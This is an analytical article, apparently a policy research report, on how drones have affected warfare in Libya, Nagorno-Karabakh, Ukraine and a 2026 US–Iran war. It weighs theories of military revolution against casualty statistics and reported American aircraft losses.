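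Turkey also fought the Syrian army around Idlib in early 2020. Its forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed Syrian air defenses, and attacked with drones and artillery. When the Syrians switched from cell phones to paper messages, Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage. Syrian air defenses also shot down ten Turkish drones within a few days. Rebels and the Islamic State used mostly small drones, which did little damage. The Syrian government, the Kurds and the Islamic State each came close to collapse at some point, but none of them used drones to mount a counteroffensive.

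Azerbaijan was already stronger than Armenia when its drones succeeded in Nagorno-Karabakh, the war that looks like the best case for a military revolution. It spent more than three times as much on defense, and most of Armenia's air defenses dated from the 1960s and 1970s. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 propeller planes into remotely piloted decoys and flew them toward Armenian positions. Armenian crews switched on their radars, which revealed where they were. Azerbaijan then attacked the radars with missiles and with loitering munitions, which are one-way attack drones that circle until they find a target, while Turkish equipment jammed other radars. After that, TB2 drones could hunt vehicles with little risk, and Armenia lost about a third of its tanks in the war. When Armenia received newer air defenses late in the war, they shot down some of the drones. Fog then kept drones out of the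 decisive battle, for the city of Shusha. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, and helped take it in street fighting.

These cases are good evidence that large drones need help against a competent air defense, but weaker evidence that stronger militaries keep their lead. In Libya, the weaker side eventually won because Turkey, a middle-sized power, gave it drones and the equipment to protect them. Azerbaijan was stronger than Armenia, but with a defense budget of only $2.2 billion it suppressed an air defense and destroyed armor from the air, as the American-led coalition did to Iraq in 1991. Drones can favor the stronger side in each local war while still giving more countries an ability that few used to have.

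### Skill against equipment

The theory adapts an argument that Stephen Biddle made about land warfare in his 2004 book *Military Power*. By the First World War, artillery and machine guns could kill almost any soldiers who advanced in the open. Armies responded with what Biddle calls the modern system, in which troops spread out, use cover and move in small groups while other weapons suppress the enemy's fire. Commanders defend in depth and keep reserves, so that one breakthrough does not lose the battle. Biddle calls these methods "force employment" and argues that they explain victory and defeat better than equipment does. The same methods also protect soldiers from modern sensors and precise weapons. Armenian troops instead moved in large groups, in the open and in daylight, and drones kept hitting them for days.

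Some analysts apply the same reasoning to Ukraine. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) start from the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry." Drones may likewise look dominant because the armies facing them maneuver badly. An analyst in *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, from the British defense institute RUSI, credits Ukraine's better results partly to drones but much more to the way Ukrainian forces now combine them with infantry and artillery.

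If Biddle is right, the advantage goes to skilled armies, which need not be rich. The Syrian army's paper messages, for example, cost almost nothing. Force employment is therefore an uncertain source of advantage for the United States, because an adversary can also learn to disperse and hide from American weapons. Calcara and colleagues accept that technology matters much more in the air than on land. Trained soldiers with rifles and explosives can threaten an armored column, but they cannot shoot down a high-flying bomber. The case for a lasting American lead in the air therefore depends on air warfare remaining expensive, which Horowitz and Hammes doubt.

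### Who can adopt a new weapon?

Long before he wrote about precise mass, Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* to explain how military innovations spread. A military needs money to buy a new technology and may also need to reorganize to use it well. The money matters less if civilian industry already makes similar products. Reorganizing is easier for a military that experiments, defines its purpose broadly and has not become fixed in old habits.

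A technology that is cheap and fits into existing units should spread fast and reduce the gap between strong and weak militaries. If the technology is expensive but requires little reorganization, rich countries benefit most. If it requires a lot of reorganization, a rich military can fall behind a more flexible one, as Britain did with aircraft carriers. A cheap weapon does not always spread. Almost any armed group could afford suicide bombing, but some older groups, such as the Provisional IRA, never adopted it.

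The theory can therefore support either side of the argument about drones. FPV drones are cheap and use civilian parts, which suggests they will spread quickly. But soldiers who use them also need training, repairs, software and someone to find targets. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025), who interviewed people on site in Ukraine, emphasize the "ecosystem" of soldiers, volunteers, charities and drone schools that Ukraine built in wartime with much help from civilians. A large peacetime military, with established branches and careers built around crewed aircraft and ships, may find it harder to build such a system than to pay for the drones. Collaborative combat aircraft, by contrast, favor countries that already have strong air forces, because these aircraft need advanced fighters to work with.

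Horowitz used to be more skeptical of drones. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016) that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" because air defenses could shoot them down. The debate then was about large armed drones that their owners expected to get back. His later view is consistent with his theory, because a drone that costs a few thousand dollars places very different demands on its buyer.

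### Are drones a revolution in military affairs?

Much of this dispute is over whether drones amount to a "revolution in military affairs," a rare change in how wars are fought that needs both new technology and new ways of using it. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* notes that the analyst Andrew Krepinevich counted only ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century. It also cites six inventions whose effects Biddle thought people had overestimated at first, including the machine gun, the airplane and the atom bomb. That list is a reason to be cautious about early predictions, but it hardly shows that such inventions are unimportant.

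Layton Mandle, a fellow at the US Army War College, argues against calling drones revolutionary in *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems*. He says that they have not changed the outcomes of wars, that they become less effective as countermeasures improve, and that they still depend on people. Ukraine could make millions of drones and still run short of soldiers. He cites reports that FPV drones destroyed only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, and that most of their strikes hit vehicles that mines or antitank missiles had already stopped.

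Mandle's evidence runs only to about the end of 2024, and some of it is now outdated. Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) cites Ukrainian estimates that drones caused more than 70 percent of battlefield losses on both sides in 2025. That figure covers more than vehicles, so it does not directly contradict his, but it suggests that drones are more than a minor addition to mines and missiles. Mandle also expected that Russia's larger army would outlast Ukraine's and that the two sides would have to discuss peace terms in 2025. His point about human control has held up better, since people still pilot most drones. He thinks fully autonomous swarms could be revolutionary, because only another swarm would be fast enough to fight them.

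Davis, in a December 2025 article from the same college's press, thinks cheap drones have already transformed the character of war. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defense minister, titled his April 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, sees a tactical revolution but doubts that drones will stay dominant as countermeasures develop.

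Whether drones count as a military revolution has little bearing on whether they will erode the American advantage. Many analysts called the 1991 Gulf War a revolution in military affairs, and it increased the American lead. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't Antithetical to Maneuver Warfare* argues that drones are a revolution too, and that they can add to the US Army's existing strengths in speed and initiative. Conversely, a weapon that changes tactics only a little could still make American bases much more expensive to defend.

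### How the theory has held up since 2022

The theory matched the performance of large drones in the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion. TB2 drones helped Ukraine stop Russian columns while Russian air defenses were disorganized. Once those defenses were in place, a Ukrainian pilot called the drones "almost useless." Russia shot down eight or nine of the roughly 20 that Ukraine reportedly owned. *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (2023), by four of the original authors, repeats the case that such aircraft are an evolution rather than a revolution.

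That case does not cover the drones that later became most common. *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* covers drones with a takeoff weight above 600 kilograms, and a Shahed-136 weighs about 200. The paper leaves out the smallest drones on the expectation that they would have tactical effects at most. But cutting off supplies can affect a whole campaign, and the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) reports that from early 2025 Russia systematically used FPV drones and loitering munitions against Ukrainian supply routes.

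One-way attack drones also undermine the study's use of low losses as the measure of success. That measure makes sense for a TB2, which is meant to fly home, but the owner of a Shahed cares about the cost of each hit. Attackers also don't always have to win both halves of the contest. The United States depends on many airfields and other sites that cannot be moved or hidden, and a drone can fly to their coordinates without having to search for them.

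The 2022 paper answers some of this. It argues that a drone good enough to survive modern defenses would no longer be cheap, and the higher price of Russia's jet-powered models supports that. It concedes that large numbers "might very well yield an offensive advantage," but points out that defenders can use large numbers too. It also suggests that autonomous machines could fly into incoming drones and form "a sort of aerial minefield." Ukraine's interceptor drones come close to that, although people still operate them, often from hundreds of kilometers away, according to The Insider, a Russian independent outlet. These interceptors support the prediction that defenses would adapt, but Ukraine is poorer than Russia and adapted partly with cheap equipment.

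The authors had also found no weaker side that could quickly make enough drones to offset its inferiority. Ukraine did much of this. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian production grew from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. But Ukraine had a lot of Western money, weapons and intelligence, so it is not a pure case of a weak state catching up by itself.

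There is a danger that the theory can explain any result. If drones fail, the defense was good, and if they succeed, the defender must have been careless or badly equipped. To avoid this, a fair test has to judge the defender's equipment and training before the attack. Several observations would then count against the theory:

- Cheap drones keep getting through a modern, well-crewed air defense without jamming, decoys or attacks on its radars, at a cost the attacker can sustain.
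- A weaker state reverses the course of a war mainly with its own drones, without a powerful supporter.
- Units that hide, disperse and coordinate well lose as many people and vehicles to drones as units that do not.
- A new type of drone appears, and defenders fail to recover even when they have time and money to adapt.

Ukraine's raids on Russia come closest to the first of these. The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukrainian drones and cruise missiles struck targets in Moscow on May 17, 2026, including a heavily defended refinery. But Small Wars Journal attributes the growing reach of Ukrainian drones to a campaign against Russian radars and air defenses, which is the preparation an attacker needs according to the theory. The last of these has not happened with Russia's jet-powered drones, because Ukraine's defenses recovered within months.

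According to Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026), Russia's defense minister promised a layered air defense against drones across the whole country by November. That defense would be a harder test of the theory. If Russia builds it and trains the crews, and Ukrainian drones still reach the refineries as often as before without first disabling Russian radars, the theory will have failed on the question it was designed to answer.

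## What have drones changed in the ground war in Ukraine?

The contest between hiding and finding, which Calcara and colleagues studied in air warfare, now also dominates the ground war in Ukraine. Within about 20 kilometers of the front, soldiers have to assume that a drone may be watching them and another could soon attack. Drones cause most of the casualties, and neither army can gather a large force near the front without exposing it to heavy losses. Analysts still disagree about whether drones caused the long stalemate or were merely effective during it.

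### The share of casualties

The most detailed recent figure comes from the Ukrainian government. In September 2026, drones killed or badly wounded 32,739 of the 46,230 Russian soldiers that Ukraine counted as casualties, or about 70 percent, according to *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026). Units record each drone strike on video in Delta, the Ukrainian military's combat software, and Brave1, a defense technology organization, checks the footage. The 46,230 total comes separately from the general staff. If the true total were 40,000, the drones' share would be 82 percent. Units also earn points for verified hits and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

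The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) attributed around 80 percent of all casualties in the spring of 2026 to drones, but did not explain how it reached that figure. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, wrote that the usual claim of 60 to 70 percent was probably about right.

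| Share | Period | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% | To about the end of 2024 | Vehicles that FPV drones destroyed | Reports cited by Mandle |
| 60–70% | 2024–25 | Casualties from all kinds of drone | A common claim that Jajcay found plausible |
| More than 70% | 2025 | Battlefield losses on both sides | Ukrainian estimates cited by Meduza |
| About 80% | Spring 2026 | Casualties on both sides | No method given by The Kyiv Independent |
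| About 70% | September 2026 | Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded | Video-checked strikes, divided by the general staff's total |

The lowest figure covers only FPV drones and only vehicles, which are much harder to destroy than people. The other figures also count heavier drones that drop bombs, often at night. Some of the remaining differences come from how officials assign credit. If a mortar wounds a soldier and a drone then kills him, the video shows a drone kill. But if a drone finds a group of soldiers and directs a howitzer at them, the howitzer gets credit for the casualties. CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) concluded that finding targets was still a more important job for drones than attacking them.

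### How often FPV drones hit

Most videos of drone attacks show successes, so they say little about how often drones fail. Jajcay kept records of his own team's flights in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. Out of every 100 sorties:

- 43 hit the intended target and exploded.
- 31 failed because of enemy jamming.
- About 10 hit the target but did not explode.
- About 3 failed because Ukrainian forces had switched on their own jammers without warning.
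- At least 3 failed because another drone was using the same frequency.

If these categories do not overlap, about ten more sorties failed for other reasons, such as dead batteries or crashes into trees and power lines. The success rate falls to between 20 and 30 percent if it includes missions the team had to refuse because of weather, jamming or technical faults. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter.

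Pilots could lose the drone's video even without jamming. The pilot might be 10 kilometers away, and hills or buildings blocked the radio signal as the drone descended. Some pilots climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped it would keep going after the picture disappeared. That might work against a truck, but it worked poorly against a target as small as a doorway. A dozen teams sometimes shared a handful of frequencies, and a team could wait half an hour for its turn. Few of the drones had night cameras, although winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours.

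Each sortie used about $500 of equipment, so a successful hit cost nearly $1,200. A mortar shell cost less than $100, and a good mortar crew could fire within five minutes of a request, compared with about 15 minutes for a drone. Most of the team's targets had already been hit by another weapon. Only a few percent of missions accomplished something that no other weapon could have.

These records come from one team on one part of the front, and some of the waste came from commanders who ordered flights into known jamming. But the weaknesses were not unique to this team. Watling (2025) used Ukrainian military statistics and interviews with many units in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for RUSI. He found that most FPV kills happened within three kilometers of the foremost Ukrainian positions, either in front of or behind them, partly because attacks on pilots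 had forced them to work from farther back. Senior drone officers told him that Ukraine used FPV drones very inefficiently because it lacked other weapons.

Fog remains a problem for drones in late 2026. On November 13, Russian troops attacked in fog toward the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces counted 437 Russian soldiers hit that day, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

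Drones that fail more than half the time can still cause most of the casualties if an army has enough of them. If each drone has a 43 percent chance of hitting its target, three drones have an 81 percent chance of at least one hit, though the chance is lower if a single jammer can bring down all three.

### Why attacks stall

In a traditional breakthrough, an army secretly gathers tanks, infantry and artillery opposite a weak point. Engineers clear a path through the mines, and the attackers pass through before the defender can bring up reserves. Ukraine trained for such an attack before its failed 2023 offensive. Both sides now find these attacks hard to carry out, and Watling explains why.

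Drones and other sensors usually reveal attackers while they are still assembling, so the defender has time to lay mines in their path. Accurate long-range weapons can then target the most important vehicles, such as those that clear mines. If the mine-clearing vehicles are destroyed before they reach the minefield, the tanks behind them cannot get through. The defender also does not need to move many troops to the threatened sector, because drones and artillery in neighboring sectors can reach it.

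Even a successful attack soon needs ammunition, food and fresh troops. The vehicles that bring them are often easier to hit than soldiers who have taken cover. By 2025 Ukraine had created a belt about 30 kilometers deep in which it could systematically attack Russian forces. A truck traveling at 40 kilometers per hour would need 45 minutes to cross it. The attackers use up supplies faster than they can replace them and have to stop before the defense collapses.

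Russia adapted by sending soldiers forward in groups of two to five. They carry several days of supplies and hide under sheets that block their body heat from thermal cameras. A commander watching through a drone guides them by radio. Once enough have gathered near Ukrainian positions, others follow on motorcycles, buggies and sometimes armored vehicles, preferably in bad weather.

This method can take ground, but slowly and with heavy casualties. Ukraine's defense minister said that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia occupied another 141 square kilometers that month, or about 250 casualties per square kilometer. Russian military bloggers estimated that soldiers survived an average of 20 to 35 minutes after reaching certain parts of the front, according to CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front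 lines against Ukraine's drones*. This estimate can apply only to the worst sectors, since Russian troops elsewhere hold their positions for days.

Ukrainian soldiers live under similar conditions. Medical posts are often more than seven kilometers behind the forward positions, and the wounded usually have to wait for darkness. After a ground robot reaches them, the trip to a medical post often takes another two or three hours.

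### Countermeasures and copying

Fiber-optic drones unwind a thin cable as they fly, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. They use no radio signal that can be jammed, and hills do not block the connection. A drone can also land beside a road and wait for a truck. However, the cable can snag, so the drone cannot easily circle a target or double back. Jajcay reported that 10 kilometers of cable roughly doubled the price of a drone, and that several pilots he knew resisted using fiber-optic drones.

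Russia invested heavily in fiber-optic drones. In mid-2025, they helped it threaten every road into the cities of Pokrovsk and Kostyantynivka, according to a Ukrainian official cited by ISW. Russian troops then advanced quickly near Pokrovsk after months of slow fighting. But by the spring of 2026, the price of a 50-kilometer spool of fiber-optic cable had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a radio-controlled FPV drone can cost $350. Both armies buy most of their cable from China, but Ukraine uses much less of it, so the higher price hurt Russia more.

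Other countermeasures are simpler. Troops hang nets over supply roads and put mesh around artillery. Interceptor drones bring down Russian reconnaissance drones, so Russian gunners and pilots find fewer targets. Both sides hunt drone pilots, who have to stay still while they fly. Pilots can give away their position even when they control the drone by cable.

Ground robots help by taking over supply runs, which are among the most dangerous jobs near the front. Ukraine's robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The total includes deliveries and evacuations of the wounded. A driver can steer a robot from far behind the front, because a two-second video delay matters little at 15 kilometers per hour. The same delay would probably make an FPV drone crash. Ukrainian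 units began airlifting wounded soldiers with large drones in October, but had done so only ten times by early December.

Innovations like these spread quickly. Bronk and Watling (2024) found in *Mass Precision Strike* that a drone force had to update its software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to stay effective. Ukraine was the first to use racing drones as FPV weapons, but Russia was already using them against Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Both sides could buy the parts commercially, and both had volunteers who built drones and trained pilots.

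Skilled units are harder to copy than equipment. When Russia tried to recruit students as drone pilots, it reached only 16 percent of its target in four months, according to Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator. He also says Russia lowered its standards when it expanded Rubicon, its best drone unit, and weakened ordinary brigades by moving their drone crews into a central force. Russia had no replacement for Starlink, the satellite internet service, when it lost access in 2026, while Ukrainian units could still use it.

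### Has either side gained an edge?

In early 2024, CNAS concluded that drones had given neither side a decisive advantage because each quickly copied the other. It also expected artillery to remain the dominant weapon, since even many small drones could not match the explosive power of a barrage. Drones have since become the main cause of casualties. But soldiers now move in such small groups that there are fewer targets worth a barrage, and Ukraine increased drone production partly because other weapons were scarce.

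The balance has shifted twice since then. Rob Lee, a specialist on the Russian military, thinks Russia closed the gap in 2025 without overtaking Ukraine, and that this partly explains its advances that year. In 2026 Ukraine pulled ahead again. Its commanders learned to find and kill the small Russian groups slipping through their lines, and they attacked more targets between 20 and 200 kilometers behind the front. The number of strikes beyond 20 kilometers doubled between March and early May. Putiata says Russian units moved depots and command posts that had been 60 to 80 kilometers behind the front back to 100 kilometers or more, and that some units cut their use of diesel fuel by up to 20 percent.

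*Inside Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi That Sees Its Troops Gaining Ground* (Altman, 2026) reports that Ukrainian troops were slowly advancing in part of the east by September. In December, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces' monthly losses had fallen by 25 percent in four months even though they were attacking on two fronts. *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months* (Fenbert, 2026) notes that Ukraine keeps its actual losses secret, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

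Russia suffered its worst month of the war in October, and Ukraine reported a daily record of 2,980 Russian losses on November 8. Drones are only part of the explanation. *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Moscow wanted to show progress during peace talks and gave its officers deadlines for taking ground. A Ukrainian corps told Rushton that a commander with a deadline cannot call off a failing attack. Ukraine now has an edge, but slow advances and fewer casualties are not a decisive victory, so the judgment from 2024 still holds in that respect.

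### The dispute over the stalemate

Salinas and LeVay attribute the drones' apparent dominance to poor maneuver, mainly by Russia. In 2022, Russian columns near Kyiv outran their supplies, and Russian tanks advanced without enough infantry to protect them. Russia never gained control of the air. After these failures, its army dug in, and fixed positions are good targets for drones. An army that could move quickly would overrun the launch sites or force the drone pilots to flee. Salinas and LeVay had earlier described drones as the leading edge of a military revolution, and they still concede that Western analysts may have been too quick to judge Russia by Western ideas of how to fight well.

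The order of events supports part of their argument, because Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed before the country greatly expanded drone production in 2024. Attacking forces were already suffering heavy losses because of minefields, shelling and a lack of air cover, although small reconnaissance drones were by then watching the front and directing artillery fire. FPV drones therefore cannot have started the stalemate, but they may well have prolonged it.

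A shortage of soldiers does not by itself explain the stalemate, because a thinly held line should be easy to break. Watling reports that Ukraine's recruitment problems left gaps and that Russian infantry slipped through them. Drones made it dangerous to follow those soldiers with the larger forces needed for a breakthrough. Russia had also neglected its infantry, so the troops who got through were too poorly trained and supported to exploit the openings. Russia might have broken through if there had been no drones, or if its troops had been better.

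The most useful evidence on skill comes from a few Ukrainian assault units that have learned to attack under these conditions. Over five to ten days, they shoot down Russian reconnaissance drones, locate the enemy's guns and drone pilots, and destroy them with artillery and drones. Bomber drones then mine the supply roads. FPV drones keep the defenders from moving until infantry arrives in armored vehicles, preferably in bad weather or at the time of day when thermal cameras work poorly. Two commanders estimated that they lost 5 to 10 percent of their force in successful attacks of this kind, compared with as much as 50 percent in failed attacks without these methods. That comparison exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out any failures of the new method.

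These attacks also show why drones need other weapons. The assault force uses powerful jammers to protect itself from Russian drones, but they also interfere with its own drones. Unguided artillery still works, and its larger shells can collapse a trench that an FPV drone would barely damage. Bronk and Watling similarly concluded in 2024 that drones depend on artillery, electronic warfare and air defense to be effective, and do not remove the need for traditional guns.

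Skill can therefore make attacks possible again, but it has not brought back rapid breakthroughs. Even the best units take one small area at a time, then dig in to prepare for the next.

### What would change for American forces

The United States would bring air power that neither Russia nor Ukraine has had over the front. Both sides kept enough long-range air defenses to stop the other's aircraft from flying freely, so American aircraft would first have to suppress similar defenses. They could then bomb depots, command posts and artillery with much heavier weapons than a drone can carry. Ukraine's strikes on Russian supplies suggest how much this would help. Larger reconnaissance drone teams would also be vulnerable, because their equipment weighs up to 1.5 tons and their radio signals can reveal their position.

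FPV crews would be much harder to eliminate from the air, because a few people can operate these drones from a cellar or a covered trench. A fighter patrolling at high altitude also cannot stop a quadcopter flying just above the trees. American troops would still have to spread out, hide from above and protect their supply routes. They would also need to coordinate their jammers with their own drones and radios, since poor coordination brought down some of Jajcay's drones. Watling estimates that an attack by one company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers, may now need a battalion's worth of support.

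It is uncertain how much a fast-moving American army could avoid these problems. Salinas and LeVay point out that the war has produced no large battle in which both armies had plenty of drones and met before either could prepare defenses. Ukraine and Russia have also had years to lay mines, hang nets and learn the ground along a slow-moving front. American troops might not face all of that in the first days of a war, but they would face more of it if the war dragged on.

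Ukraine's choice of weapons is a weaker guide, since it relied on FPV drones partly because it was short of shells, missiles and soldiers. Jajcay advised NATO armies against buying them and preferred well-supplied mortar teams, with fewer, better-made attack drones for difficult targets. His advice makes more sense for an army with plenty of ammunition than for Ukraine, but it predates the improvements of 2026. It also doesn't cover the drones an enemy would use. Bronk and Watling warn that massed drones could inflict crippling losses on a force that hasn't prepared for them, though preparation can make them less effective.

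The added danger to the United States depends heavily on whether a war requires ground troops. American ships and aircraft can attack from far beyond the range of FPV drones launched from the front, but troops sent to take and hold territory would have to come within that range, even if American aircraft controlled the sky above them.

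## What did Iran's drones do to American forces in 2026?

Because the United States fought Iran mainly from the air and the sea, few of its troops came within reach of the kind of FPV drones that dominate the front in Ukraine. But Iran could reach many of the bases that American aircraft needed with one-way attack drones and ballistic missiles. A drone attack killed six American soldiers on the second day of the war, and later waves of drones helped use up the interceptor missiles that protect American bases. The drones did not stop the American bombing, and Iran's missiles damaged more parked aircraft than its drones are known to have.

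### The course of the war

The war began on February 28, when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders. The United States called the campaign Operation Epic Fury. Iran retaliated the same day, and one of its drones struck the American naval base in Bahrain, as Scanlon (2026) reported for Defense News. The main campaign lasted until a ceasefire on April 7.

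Some strikes resumed within weeks. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17, but talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report to Congress by the Pentagon's inspector general. In July the United States bombed Iran for another two weeks. Iran attacked at least nine American outposts that month, an American official said in The Intercept's *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*. In September an Iranian missile attack damaged nine American aircraft in Jordan.

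On December 7, talks were still stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in March, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US Navy was blockading Iran's ports. Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage that tankers use to carry oil and gas out of the Persian Gulf.

### What Iran launched

CSIS counted every drone and missile that defenders detected in Iran's attacks on the Gulf states from March 1 to March 8, including those they shot down. Its data came partly from announcements by the Gulf states' defense ministries. Drones made up about 71 percent of the total. Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles on March 1, then between 190 and 392 drones and missiles a day. CSIS interprets the first wave as an attempt to overwhelm the defenses and the later attacks as a pace that Iran could sustain.

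Iran aimed many of these drones at targets other than American forces. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422, about two-thirds of all the drones in the data, and Iran's targets there included commercial districts and ports. Missiles made up a larger share of the attacks on two countries with major American bases, at 49 percent in Kuwait and 68 percent in Qatar, where American aircraft use Al Udeid. CSIS suggests that Iran chose missiles when it wanted speed and a better chance of hitting a military target.

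Iran and its allied militias had launched about 4,400 one-way attack drones by the ceasefire, and defenders stopped about 90 percent of them, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Drone Strategy (Part 1)*. Roughly 440 therefore got through across the region. It is unclear how many hit American bases, because US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, refuses to discuss the damage.

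American and Israeli bombing reduced the launches but did not end them. Central Command said in late March that Iran's launch rate had fallen by more than 90 percent, but the size of the fall depends on the starting point. In early April, Iran and the militias were still launching 20 to 50 drones a day. That was at least 94 percent below the wave of March 1, but between 70 and 90 percent below the average for the week after March 1, which CSIS's figures imply was about 180 drones a day. The Washington Institute counts about 137 drone attacks on the day of the ceasefire.

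Iran could keep launching drones because they need little more than a small airstrip or a vehicle to take off. Crews spread out and hid their drones in tunnels and civilian buildings. They also chose their targets more carefully as the war went on. In the first days they sent many drones at well-known landmarks such as high-rise buildings. Later they targeted airports, fuel tanks, radars and parked military aircraft, where a single hit could do more harm.

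Like Ukraine, Iran had help from a larger power. Wreckage in the Emirates suggested that Iran had used at least one Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, with a Russian navigation system that resists jamming. A former Pentagon consultant told The Intercept that Russia had also helped Iran find targets.

### Which weapons hit American aircraft?

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged by October 5. The May edition listed 42, including 25 drones. Of the 39 aircraft added since then, 24 were drones.

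Part of the increase came from late disclosure. The new edition includes helicopter losses from the inspector general's report (Scanlon (2026), *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles*). Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former Justice Department official, points out that the report contained information the administration had withheld from the public (Goldsmith (2026), *Inspectors General Live!*). The list relies on public sources, and The Aviationist found notable omissions in the May edition (*Congressional Report on Operation Epic Fury Lists 42 U.S. Aircraft Damaged* (2026)), so the true number may be higher still.

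Sorted by cause, the 81 aircraft look like this:

| Cause | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone attack on a base | 15 | 0 |
| Shot down or hit in flight, other than by friendly forces | 5 | 48 |
| Destroyed on purpose during rescue missions | 6 | 0 |
| Friendly fire | 3 | 0 |
| Accidents and other crashes | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 49 |

The list attributes none of these losses to an Iranian drone alone. Of the 15 aircraft hit on the ground, nine were in Jordan in September. *Iran Damages US A-10, F-15s with Missile Attack on Air Base* (Gordon, 2026) attributes that attack to ballistic missiles. The attack severely damaged an A-10 attack jet and lightly damaged eight F-15 fighters, which later returned to service. The other six were hit in March at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, where Iran used missiles and drones together. Five were KC-135 tankers, which refuel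 other aircraft in flight.

The sixth was an E-3 Sentry, which carries a large radar and directs other aircraft in battle. The United States had only 16 of them and had sent six to the Middle East. It is unclear whether Iran destroyed this one or only damaged it. The Congressional Research Service lists it as damaged but also cites a September article that reported "a direct hit." *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a Washington Post report that the aircraft had been on an unprotected taxiway, so parking it somewhere better protected might have saved it.

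Accounts also differ on what shot down three F-15E fighters over Kuwait at the start of March. CSIS blamed Kuwaiti "air defenses," which suggests missiles fired from the ground. Scanlon later wrote, more specifically, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot them down by mistake. Both describe it as Kuwaiti friendly fire, and all six crew members survived. On December 4 the United States lost an F-16 over the Strait of Hormuz, and Central Command has preliminarily blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Two people told ABC News that an American drone boat rescued the pilot.

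If that finding holds, friendly fire has destroyed four American fighters in this war, and Iran has shot down one. Drones may have contributed to the friendly fire losses. In both friendly fire incidents, Iranian drones and missiles were in the air at about the time of the mistake, and a crowded sky gives crews less time to tell friend from enemy.

Drones also seem to have helped Iran with the fighter it did shoot down, an F-15E in April. *How Iran Adapted Its Attacks as U.S. War Munitions Dwindled* (Schmitt and Cooper, 2026) reports that a swarm of loitering drones tracked the jet and sent its position, speed and direction to troops on the ground, who then hit it with a shoulder-fired missile. Such missiles reach only low-flying aircraft. *What the Iran war is teaching the US about air superiority* (Roza, 2026) notes that two-thirds of the US Air Force planes Iraq shot down in the 1991 Gulf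 War were below 12,000 feet.

The largest group on the list is the MQ-9 Reaper, a big, slow American drone that watches targets and fires missiles at them. Iran shot down 45, about a quarter of the fleet by the Washington Post's estimate, even though American forces had by then destroyed most of Iran's air defenses. Calcara and colleagues had argued in 2022 that large drones survive poorly against a competent air defense, and the Reapers did badly against a much weakened one. Commanders may also have sent Reapers where they would not have risked a pilot, in which case some of these losses came from keeping American crews out of danger.

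### Deaths and damage at the bases

Iran's deadliest attack on Americans was a drone strike on March 1 that killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. They were six of the seven service members the DoD Inspector General counts as killed in action between February 28 and June 30. Another 417 were wounded. Seven more died in non-hostile events, including the six-person crew of a tanker aircraft that crashed in Iraq. The Intercept argues that the official casualty figures are far too low.

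The official who spoke to The Intercept blamed the early casualties on a lack of overhead protection. A reinforced roof costs much less than a missile battery and needs no crew, so some of these deaths may reflect poor preparation more than a new kind of weapon.

Four more soldiers died in mid-July. A ballistic missile killed three at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. The fourth died in Erbil, Iraq, after a drone attack, during what Central Command called a "controlled detonation" of the downed drone.

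Iran also attacked the equipment that American air power depends on. Bertrand and Cohen of CNN reported that it damaged at least nine American sites in the first 48 hours and apparently destroyed several important radars. Kelly Grieco, a senior fellow at the Stimson Center, grouped Iran's targets into radars and communications, tankers, and the E-3. She told Scanlon that the choice of targets suggested "deliberate doctrine, or something close enough to it." In The i Paper's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026), Christoph Bergs of RUSI saw the same pattern and thought one-way attack drones had done much of the damage.

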